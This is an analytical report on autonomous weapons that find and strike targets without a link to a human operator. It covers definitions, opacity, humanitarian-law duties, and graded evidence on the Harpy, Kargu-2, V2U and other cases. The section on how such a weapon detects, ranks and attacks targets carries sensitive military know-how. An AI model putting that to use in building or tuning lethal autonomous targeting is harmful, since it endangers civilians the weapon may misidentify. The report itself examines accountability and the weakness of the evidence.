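# Autonomous weapons that operate without communicating with people: evidence, assessment and accountability

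## What is an autonomous weapon that does not communicate with people?

An autonomous weapon that does not communicate with people finds and attacks a target after launch without a radio, cable or satellite connection to a person. A simple example is a small aircraft with a camera, a computer and an explosive charge, but no antenna. Its crew loads terrain images and a program trained to recognise certain objects, then launches it. After that, the crew cannot see through its camera or call it back. If the program mistakes a roof for a fuel tank, the crew cannot find out until after the attack, and may never find out.

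Russia has reportedly flown drones of this kind in Ukraine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relays an August 2026 New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators described Russian drones with video cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator. One of them exploded at an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The account comes from one side of the war, as does much of the public evidence on these weapons, but the investigators had wreckage to examine.

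According to that account, nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, and nobody had chosen its target. A weapon can have either property without the other.

### What counts as autonomous

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, was last updated in January 2023. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator"; to engage a target is to attack it. The full passage, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided that they could pick and attack a target without further input. So a weapon with a live link to an operator still counts as autonomous if it can do this alone.

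The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, uses nearly the same core definition. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that the weapon strikes when input from its surroundings fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a tank. As a result, the ICRC says, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. According to an older, blunter statement of the ICRC position, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

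An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster A News points out. Read literally, the definition would include a mine that explodes when its sensor detects a passing ship. But the Pentagon explicitly excludes mines, along with cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by wire or laser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

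According to the same briefing, no definition has international agreement. The American one may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the term to cover the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones, because they think the decision to kill is moving to that software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller revision. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own would fall under either version.

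Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that machines execute their programming and do not decide or choose anything. In this sense, a drone "selects" a target when its program finds that part of a camera image matches a stored or learned pattern closely enough, and steers the aircraft there.

### In, on and out of the loop

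Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking it. In US usage, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, a human is *in the loop* when the weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects targets itself but an operator can monitor the attack and halt it. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

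Terms such as "human-in-the-loop" are a poor guide to how much contact people keep with a weapon. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself to a target that a person identified, and it counts as human-in-the-loop even if nobody can influence it after launch. Wood and Rebera use the term more strictly, for a system that cannot complete its task until a person steps in, for example to approve the move from one stage to the next.

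Revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 uses "human in the loop" in another sense, to describe systems in which a human initiates actions. The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the report. The doctrine also describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, but readers cannot tell how much human involvement the official was promising without knowing which sense of the phrase the official meant.

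Nobody can supervise a weapon that neither sends signals to an operator nor receives them, so either a person picked the target beforehand or the weapon picks it.

### Losing the link, lacking one, and choosing the target

A drone can lose its operator link in flight because of jamming or because a hill blocks the signal. Another may have been built without a link. In both cases, a person or the drone's software may have chosen the target.

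Hindustan Times reports that the standard practice on both sides in Ukraine is for an operator to find and designate a target, after which software guides the drone for the last seconds and keeps its lock even when jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy; the more general name is terminal guidance. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology. Such a drone may fly its last few hundred metres without any communication, but if the operator designated the vehicle, a person still chose the target.

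The Zaporizhzhia drones worked differently, if the Ukrainian account is right. Their operators sent them towards a petrol station without designating a target, and the software searched for a type of object its makers had trained it to recognise, most likely propane tanks.

Some cases fall in between. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, a specialist describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for and identifies the target alone. The operator chooses the area, but if the drone may attack anything it finds there that fits the target description, the drone selects the target under both the American and the Red Cross definitions. The American phrase "specific target groups" leaves some room for argument. A column of trucks that the operator has seen on a screen is plainly such a group, while "any truck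 in this valley" looks much more like a generalised profile.

| Who picks the target | Operator link works until impact | No operator link at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remotely piloted drone | Terminal guidance after jamming; many fire-and-forget missiles |
| The weapon | Supervised autonomous weapon, which an operator can halt | Drone without an antenna, sent to search an area |

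A weapon in the bottom right-hand cell can be simple. A drone that follows preset waypoints and then dives at the first matching object meets the US definition. It falls well short of what Bondar and Mande call "true end-to-end" autonomy, a term they reserve for a system that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite positioning, finds the target and works out how to strike it. They judge that nobody has fielded such a system and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest.

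### Why militaries give up the link

A remotely operated weapon's weak point is the link to its operator. According to CSIS, that link can be cut by electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth, which puts a low-flying drone below the horizon of its operator's antenna. Most drones that lose contact fall out of the sky or drift off course. Seawater absorbs radio waves at the frequencies that carry video, so a submerged vehicle must trail a cable, surface or operate autonomously.

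Radio signals also reveal a weapon to detectors. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry has described a Russian Molniya attack drone that has a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna, video link or radio emissions, according to the Romanian news report *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* (Mediafax). Most Ukrainian detectors work by picking up control signals, so they miss this drone, and jammers have no link to block. This is also a Ukrainian claim, based on a recovered drone.

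Other arguments for letting software pick targets would hold even with a perfect communication link. One is staffing, since CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by one first-person-view drone, the kind a pilot flies through a video feed. Another is the speed of future warfare, which the revised US doctrine cites. A military moved only by these arguments could keep a channel for stopping the weapon, but jamming and detection make that channel a liability.

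It is hard to hide a drone from the enemy without also preventing its operator from seeing what it is about to strike, because the signal that would carry that picture would also reveal the drone. A drone fitted with only a receiver could stay silent and still obey an order to abort. But the station giving the order would have to transmit, a jammer could block the signal, and the operator would have no picture on which to base the order. In these accounts, commanders lack information during the flight because the drone is hiding from the enemy, and nothing suggests a wish to keep them ignorant of how the weapon works.

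### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell what it is doing or why. A weapon that emits no signals is opaque even if its program is simple and fully documented, because nobody would know where it is or what is in front of its camera.

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell classified three further sources of opacity in algorithms. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) summarises them as deliberate corporate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and machine-learning systems whose operations even their designers cannot fully explain. For weapons, the first source should also include government secrecy.

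The distinctions matter because a remedy for one source of opacity may do nothing for another. Disclosure is a remedy for secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method as a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access. Rost thinks disclosure no longer solves the problem for the most advanced AI systems, but offers this as a hypothesis drawn from six governance arrangements, none of which concerns autonomous weapons.

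Training users who lack expertise helps only up to a point. Wood and Rebera observe that a large model can have too many internal connections for even a competent engineer to examine, and that developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. They call this opacity in practice. Opacity in principle is more fundamental. During training, the system forms part of its own program from patterns in data, and people may be unable to tell which parts of the result come from human instructions and which from those patterns.

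Some engineers hope to address this with "explainable AI", software that gives reasons for its outputs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming (2026)* warns that such models can be just as opaque in use as models without explanations. It also points out that uncertainty about how a weapon functions can affect how its owners may permissibly use it.

Some aspects of a weapon can be readable even when others are opaque. The Zaporizhzhia drones emitted nothing in flight, but Ukrainian officials said that the computer module was unencrypted and that specialists could read the terrain images and the code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. Knowing what kind of target a drone was trained to attack does not explain why its network found a match in a particular frame of video.

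Wood and Rebera show how the sources can combine. If security staff use an opaque recognition program to flag threats and it flags an unarmed person, someone can review the footage, see no weapon, and take no further action. But the same program could be built into a weapon that attacks whatever the program flags and is sent beyond connection range. Users may not know which mistakes to expect, so they cannot prevent them by limiting the weapon's use, and once a mistaken attack begins there may be nobody who can stop it.

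Watching a system at work partly makes up for not understanding it. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems and found that they had worked out theories of what the car could detect. One had seen his car swerve for a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Drivers used these theories to judge when to trust the system, though they had few ways to check them. The crew of a drone without a link has nothing to base such a theory on, because it never sees how the drone behaves.

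### Risk, and the duties of an attacker

Whether such a weapon can assess risk independently depends on which risk is meant. It might estimate the danger to itself, such as from a draining battery or gunfire, the danger to its mission, such as the chance that the object ahead is a decoy, or the danger to bystanders. A program could estimate the first two well and have no means of estimating the third. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the AI in today's drones compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. The process he described has no step for detecting bystanders near the target.

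The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, gives attackers three duties to protect civilians. *Distinction* requires them to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. *Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precaution* requires them to take all feasible care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

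Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets but miss facts that would make a soldier doubt whether to attack them. An operator with a working link to the weapon could act on such a doubt until the last moment. If there is no link, the commander has to make these judgements before launch, from the information available then, and only the program can respond to later changes on the ground.

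## Which weapons are known to have worked without an operator link?

For decades, militaries have owned weapons that search for targets without an operator link, but solid evidence about particular attacks is scarce. Documenting such an attack requires proof that nobody could communicate with the weapon when it struck and that its program, rather than a person, picked the target. A wreck without an antenna is strong evidence that nobody could communicate with the weapon, but much weaker evidence that its program picked the target, because a crew can also send a drone without an antenna to a fixed point on a map.

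### Harpy

The Harpy is a *loitering munition*, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s, and it has been in service since the 1990s. James Vincent described how it works in a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, for the Red Cross's online casebook. A ground launcher fires the Harpy into the target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours, scanning for the emissions of air-defence radars and diving on any it finds. Radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid giving away their position, but the Harpy's long flight time lets it wait for them to switch on again.

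The Harpy's crew chooses the area but not the particular radar, so the weapon meets the American definition of autonomy. The manufacturer has called it "an autonomous weapon for all weather" on its website. There is little dispute about what the Harpy does, but people disagree about how to classify it. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that some people class loitering munitions as lethal autonomous weapons and others refuse to, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades.

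The evidence for the Harpy describes its design, so it shows what the weapon can do but not what happened in any given attack. The Harpy's record is also a poor guide to later camera-guided drones. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down a street won't be carrying a high-powered radar in a backpack, but a program that recognises objects in camera images might mistake the child for a soldier.

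### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. STM advertises that its onboard learning algorithms can respond to fixed or moving targets, including people.

The Kargu-2 drone became famous because of two sentences in a report to the UN Security Council dated 8 March 2021. In it, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya described an offensive that Government of National Accord forces, with Turkish equipment, had begun a year earlier against fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets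 without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This wording is weaker evidence of an autonomous attack than newspapers suggested when they reported that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked any particular convoy, and "remotely engaged" fits a piloted drone at least as well as an autonomous one. A weapon that does not require a data connection may still have one. "Programmed to attack" describes how somebody had set up the weapons, not an attack that anyone observed.

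The report is also unclear about deaths. Vincent took a later passage to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". But in the text Rešlová reproduces, the sentence about casualties directly follows a mention of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (June 2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

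Experts disagreed about how to read the same paragraph. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or its program is flying it. A flight log, recovered software or testimony from a crew could settle the matter. Without any of those, autonomous use in Libya remains unproven, although suitable weapons were present.

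### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented case of a camera-guided drone that appears to pick its own targets. Its design changed during 2025, so evidence from one date may not apply to drones from another.

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) first noticed the V2U drone in September 2024, when cadets from a tank school in Kazan stood beside what appear to be V2Us at a public event. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in several parts of the front, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us. HUR published its findings on 9 June 2025, and John Hardie summarised them in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*.

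HUR described the V2U as a propeller-driven aircraft that carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead and takes off from a catapult. Beskrestnov has put the electric version's range at 40 to 60 kilometres and, on another occasion, at 80. A petrol version reportedly flies at least 100 kilometres. The V2U had satellite navigation, but HUR thought it could also navigate without satellites by comparing its camera view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. A downward-facing laser sensor may have helped it match the shape of the ground. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module made by the American company Nvidia, mounted on a Chinese circuit board.

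The early V2U also had an operator link. HUR found a router from the Russian company Microdrive and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider, so the drone could connect to its crew through Ukraine's phone network and a pilot could fly it by hand through its camera. HUR also wrote that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". A drone with both abilities may be a remotely piloted weapon on one flight and a supervised autonomous weapon on the next, and its wreck will look the same in either case.

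Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. The later drones navigated at low altitude with a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles.

Removing the modem made the Russian drones resistant to jamming, but a one-way drone without a modem cannot send back pictures of what it attacked, so its developers lose a source of training images and a way to learn about mistakes. Ukrainian experts have also described a reconnaissance version that could bring its images back, in which engineers replaced the warhead with extra batteries and added a parachute. Code from recovered drones suggested that a courier version was in development. It is unclear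 how widely Russia has removed the modem, because Ukraine can examine only the drones it recovers, and Russia may be flying versions with and without a link.

#### Why "likely"

In her summary, Bondar writes only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The caution fits her evidence, which is the missing communication parts, the powerful onboard computer and the way V2Us behaved in flight. She had no classified information and worked from open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and from interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts.

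The firmest finding is a physical one, that several recovered drones had no modem. The software evidence is less direct. Bondar says the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object detector, which is a program trained to mark and categorize objects in an image. A drone with that program and enough computing power could search for a target. To know that it did so in a given attack, an investigator would need a record connecting the program's output to the drone's final dive.

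Observers on the ground have tried to fill that gap by watching how V2Us behave. In the best-known example, an attack at Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission and circled before they struck. This is the most striking evidence of target selection, but an operator could have been directing the drones, since those Ukraine intercepted later, in June and July, still had modems. The best evidence that no operator could intervene comes from the drones of October and November. These likely had the same abilities as the earlier ones, but that is an inference.

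The evidence that V2Us fly as a coordinated swarm is weaker. Beskrestnov reported that they recognise one another by colours painted on their wings. Bondar finds this consistent with the images she has seen but says nobody can confirm it. Hardie, writing in June 2025, thought the drones might communicate with each other through their mobile-network or Wi-Fi equipment, and noted that HUR had not addressed swarming. Even proof of swarming would be little evidence of whether a human controlled the drones, because drones can coordinate with or without an operator.

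Several organisations have described the V2U, but they are not independent witnesses. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert on an unnamed Russian drone that has coloured wings and the same type of computer, and is launched 30 to 50 times a day. The matching details suggest that the expert was Beskrestnov or someone who had spoken to him. HUR, Beskrestnov and the soldiers Bondar interviewed are all on the same side of the war. However, they have the wrecks and have published photographs and the names of components, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim about what a drone "decided". Ukrainian investigators report a similar lack of communication equipment in a recovered Molniya and in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

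CSIS has been inconsistent about the V2U's status. Bondar and Mande judge that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy, but in the same paper CSIS urges the United States to hurry because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" is a lower standard than end-to-end autonomy. A V2U that follows a stored route and attacks what its detector finds would meet that lower standard, even though people planned the route.

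### The claimed test near Chasiv Yar

At a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human involved in the attack. The magazine reported the killings as fact in its headline (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026).

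According to Інше ТВ's report of the interview, *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), a military unit programmed ten drones to fly towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Kokhanovskyy said that the crew had no connection to the drones and could see no video, and that the drones would destroy everything they found in the area. The unit later sent piloted drones to look, and they found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

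Kokhanovskyy was not at the attack and did not name the unit, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. There is no recording of the attack, so people inferred that the ten drones had done the damage based on what operators saw afterwards through piloted drones. That inference is shaky at an active front, where artillery and ordinary drones also kill soldiers and wreck trucks. Footage of the same ground taken by the unit shortly before the launch would strengthen it, but the published accounts mention none.

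How much the unit had programmed in advance also matters. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, which relays an article from the American site Ars Technica, confirms that the drones flew a pre-programmed route to the front. A planned route is normal for an autonomous weapon and does not weaken the claim. But if the planners already knew where the truck was, they could have sent the drones to that spot, and the later inspection would have found the same wreckage. Kokhanovskyy describes a search over an area, which suggests they did not know, but his word is the only evidence for that search.

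His connection to the test is a little unclear. Інше ТВ says he supplied the technology, while РБК-Україна reports that his present company, Aero Center, had no part in the trial. He may know well what the software was meant to do but have only second-hand knowledge of what it did. As a drone maker, he has a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced autonomy, although Aero Center's new interceptor system leaves the final order to an operator.

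Wide circulation doesn't make the story more reliable, because every account goes back to the same interview. Tom's Hardware called it "the most compelling evidence yet" that an AI had killed people at its own discretion. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is more careful, noting that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will, since it says publicly that it does not field such weapons. He still thinks the report is important because other states may start preparing for autonomous weapons without waiting for proof, but that possible effect is not evidence that the report is true.

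Mako also writes that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. He cannot mean this literally, because the defence ministry promotes drones with automatic terminal guidance. One of them, the LITAVR, lets the operator control only speed during the last part of the flight. In Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the rule is that a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target, which makes more sense. A test like the one Kokhanovskyy described would break that rule. The ministry would have a reason to keep quiet about a real test and little reason to discuss an invented one, so its silence is almost no evidence either way.

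### Official statements from Ukraine

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, crews smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases. Ukraine said that the attack hit 41 aircraft and that some drones lost their signal during it. According to a Business Insider article relayed by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, these drones used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed themselves when they detected a target. If that is accurate, the drones finished their attacks without an operator link. People had chosen the air bases and the routes, but it is less clear whether they had also chosen each aircraft. A drone that strikes whichever aircraft it detects along its route comes closer to selecting its own target than one sent to a spot where planners know a bomber is parked.

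A few days earlier Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, had announced a "mothership" drone that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres. He said that it could find, identify and strike targets autonomously and that Ukraine had tested it in battle. The Institute for the Study of War considered its effectiveness and degree of autonomy unclear. Fedorov described what the system could do, and a drone that can strike autonomously may still have a working operator link.

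Fedorov, who later served as defence minister, has also spoken of tests in Crimea. To count as evidence of autonomous target selection, a statement like this needs details about who designated the targets and whether the crews kept a link. Without those details, it could describe anything from terminal guidance to a free search. Some caution is also warranted because Fedorov had earlier described full autonomy as the next step in drone warfare and said it would take years, according to Главком.

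### Mines and undersea vehicles

Naval mines attacked ships without an operator link long before drones carried cameras and neural networks. Once someone lays a mine, a sensor sets it off when a ship passes. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, held a homing torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water and released it on detecting the sound of a submarine. The mine's sensors selected the target and the torpedo chased it, with no message to or from a person. The American definition of autonomous weapons excludes mines, but this does not change how they work.

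Uncrewed submarines are harder to classify. Seawater often forces them to navigate without contact, which explains why a navy might want them to be able to attack without it, but does not show that any particular vehicle can. Such a vehicle might carry only sensors, or come up to receive permission before it fires. Calling it "autonomous" may mean only that it steers and avoids obstacles by itself. Classifying it requires knowing whether its orders and software allow it to release a weapon at something it has identified itself, and navies have good reason to keep such orders secret.

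### How most drones still work

People who operate drones in Ukraine mostly describe more limited autonomy. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that "target lock", a form of terminal guidance, is very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. This can happen even without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield "largely" keep a human in the loop.

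Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose unmanned systems unit was not involved in the claimed Chasiv Yar test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. He knows his own unit's practice, but an officer would be unlikely to tell a foreign magazine that his side breaks its own rules. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded after more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet meets its strict definition of autonomy, which requires a single weapon to navigate, detect, select and strike on its own. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration.

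The Institute for the Study of War gave technical reasons for doubt in June 2025. It said that drones with machine vision could follow a target but could not reliably tell one kind of target from another, and that neither side had used AI-controlled drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said that cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. His judgement is now dated, because by September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was testing drones on their ability to lock on to a vehicle from at least that distance. The institute also wrote its assessment months before Ukraine recovered V2Us without modems, so it is not evidence against them.

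Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, shows why claims of autonomy need checking. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in the video looked like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has described a helper program called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach, which is terminal guidance towards a target the operator has already picked. In footage from January 2024, this function failed when a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

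Russia's cheap Molniya drones usually work like the Ukrainian target lock. Onboard vision follows the designated target by contrast and movement, without classifying it as a tank or a lorry. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone, against roughly 400 Lancets. It reportedly used 30 to 50 V2Us a day in May of that year, which would come to between 900 and 1,500 if it kept up that rate for a month. That is a lot for an experimental weapon, but Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. The sceptics are therefore right that nearly all drones in this war attack targets that people have picked. But their evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian units and does little to rule out a smaller Russian fleet that works differently.

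The Blaze, a Latvian interceptor supplied to Ukraine, instead destroys itself if it loses its link to the operator. It locks on to its target by itself but waits for a person to approve the attack. Its makers value autonomy because it lets a small army run more drones with fewer people, but they have not used it to replace the link. Others expect the human role to shrink. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics predicted "practically autonomous" operations within 12 months, though not fully autonomous ones.

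### Grading the evidence

Below, the evidence that a weapon had no operator link is graded separately from the evidence that it chose its own target. "Strong" means the weapon's design is well documented and hardly anyone disputes it, or many users describe the same thing. "Fair" means there is physical evidence or repeated observation, but only from one side of a war. "Weak" means the claim rests on the word of one person or one government, or on wording that can be read another way.

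| Weapon | Main evidence | Attacked without an operator link | Picked its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Manufacturer's description of the design | Strong, as a capability | Strong: any air-defence radar it detects |
| Naval mines such as CAPTOR | Long-established design | Strong, as a capability | Strong, though US policy excludes mines |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Two sentences by a UN panel | Weak: the panel described programming | Weak |
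| V2U, first half of 2025 | Wreckage, observed flights | Unproven: recovered drones had a mobile-network link | Fair, but an operator could have intervened |
| V2U, October–November 2025 | Wreckage without a modem | Fair | Fair, by inference from software and earlier flights |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | One developer who was not present | Weak | Weak |
| Spiderweb drones that lost signal, 2025 | Ukrainian official statement | Weak | Unclear: people planned the routes |
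| Ukrainian mothership drone, 2025 | Statements by its maker and a minister | Unclear | Weak |
| Tests in Crimea | A former minister's statement | Weak | Weak |
| Drones with target lock, including the standard Molniya | Operators and manufacturers on both sides | Strong, for the last part of the flight | No: a person picks the target |
| Lancet | Operator's account, combat footage | Doubtful in the best-known case | No: a person picks the target |
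| Uncrewed submarines | Physics of radio under water | Strong for navigation, no grade for attack | No grade: physics cannot show it |

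## How does such a weapon choose a target and weigh risk on its own?

A weapon that picks its own target flies to an area, marks objects in its camera images, sorts them into categories, ranks them, and then either attacks or doesn't. People fix a large part of every step before launch by drawing boundaries, collecting training images, listing target types and choosing cut-off scores. Someone who knows those choices can predict a good deal about how the weapon will behave, even if nobody can follow the calculations inside its image-recognition program.

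### From launch to strike

Planners first choose a route, a search area and a time. These choices may matter more to civilians than anything the program does later, because the weapon can only hit what it flies over. Operators reportedly sent the Zaporizhzhia drones towards a petrol station, yet one hit an apartment building. A drone that navigates without satellites can also miscalculate its position and search the wrong area.

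Over the search area, an object detector marks anything in the camera images that looks enough like its training examples. People chose those examples and the score below which the program ignores an object. With a lower cut-off, the program detects more camouflaged tanks but also mistakes more tractors for targets. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small sets of images, which they can retrain quickly as the battlefield changes. A small training set is easier to review, but it leaves out more of what the drone may encounter. CSIS also reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. At that distance, a program may recognise a vehicle but miss the people standing beside it, who are much smaller in the image.

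The detector then gives each object a category and a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the category is to be right. People choose the list of categories, and if nobody included ambulances, the program may label an ambulance as a truck. The categories describe what a thing looks like, but whether it is lawful to attack depends on what it is doing and for whom. A civilian lorry carrying shells to the front is a lawful target, while a soldier too badly wounded to fight is not, although on camera he may look the same as a soldier taking cover. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so even a correct label of "tank" may not show whose tank it is. Before launch, somebody has to decide that everything in a certain category, in a certain place, will count as an enemy military target.

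If several objects pass, the program has to rank them. People determine the ranking by giving each type of target a value and deciding how far a high value can make up for a low confidence score.

The final step is the choice between attacking and aborting. People set the conditions for an attack and decide what the weapon does if nothing meets them. It might destroy itself, as the Blaze interceptor does when it loses its link, come down in a field, or fall back on a target that planners chose in advance. In a weapon without a link, only these instructions can stop an attack, so it goes ahead if the designers failed to foresee a reason to stop it. A designer could also let the program become less selective as the battery runs down, to avoid wasting the warhead. No public source reports such a rule, but a reviewer would want to ask about it, because a test early in the flight wouldn't reveal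 it.

Some newer systems leave people less to decide in advance. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a test by the American company Scout AI. Somebody entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. That model passed parts of the job to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones, and one drone blew up an unarmed truck without further human intervention. The company says that its software works under defined rules of engagement. But the large model produced much of the plan that human planners would otherwise have written down, so a reviewer has less to read before launch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably, and Scout AI itself expects to need at least another year of development.

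### Ranking in practice: the ALMA demonstration

The clearest public example of a weapon ranking targets is a drone demonstrated in Sweden in January 2026. BAE Systems Bofors, an arms manufacturer, included the flight in a three-day event in Karlskoga, as part of its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme. Scaleout Systems, a startup from Uppsala, supplied the onboard AI. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

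People set the mission's parameters beforehand, and one of them pressed a button to start it. They had also defined what counted as a valuable target. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна writes that the program chose targets using priorities set in advance, and TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* says it gave priority to the target with the highest value for the mission. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, by the developer, Scaleout, says the onboard logic selects targets "based on mission requirements and real-time environmental data". So the drone matched objects to a scale of values that people had given it, rather than working out for itself that engineering vehicles matter more than other vehicles.

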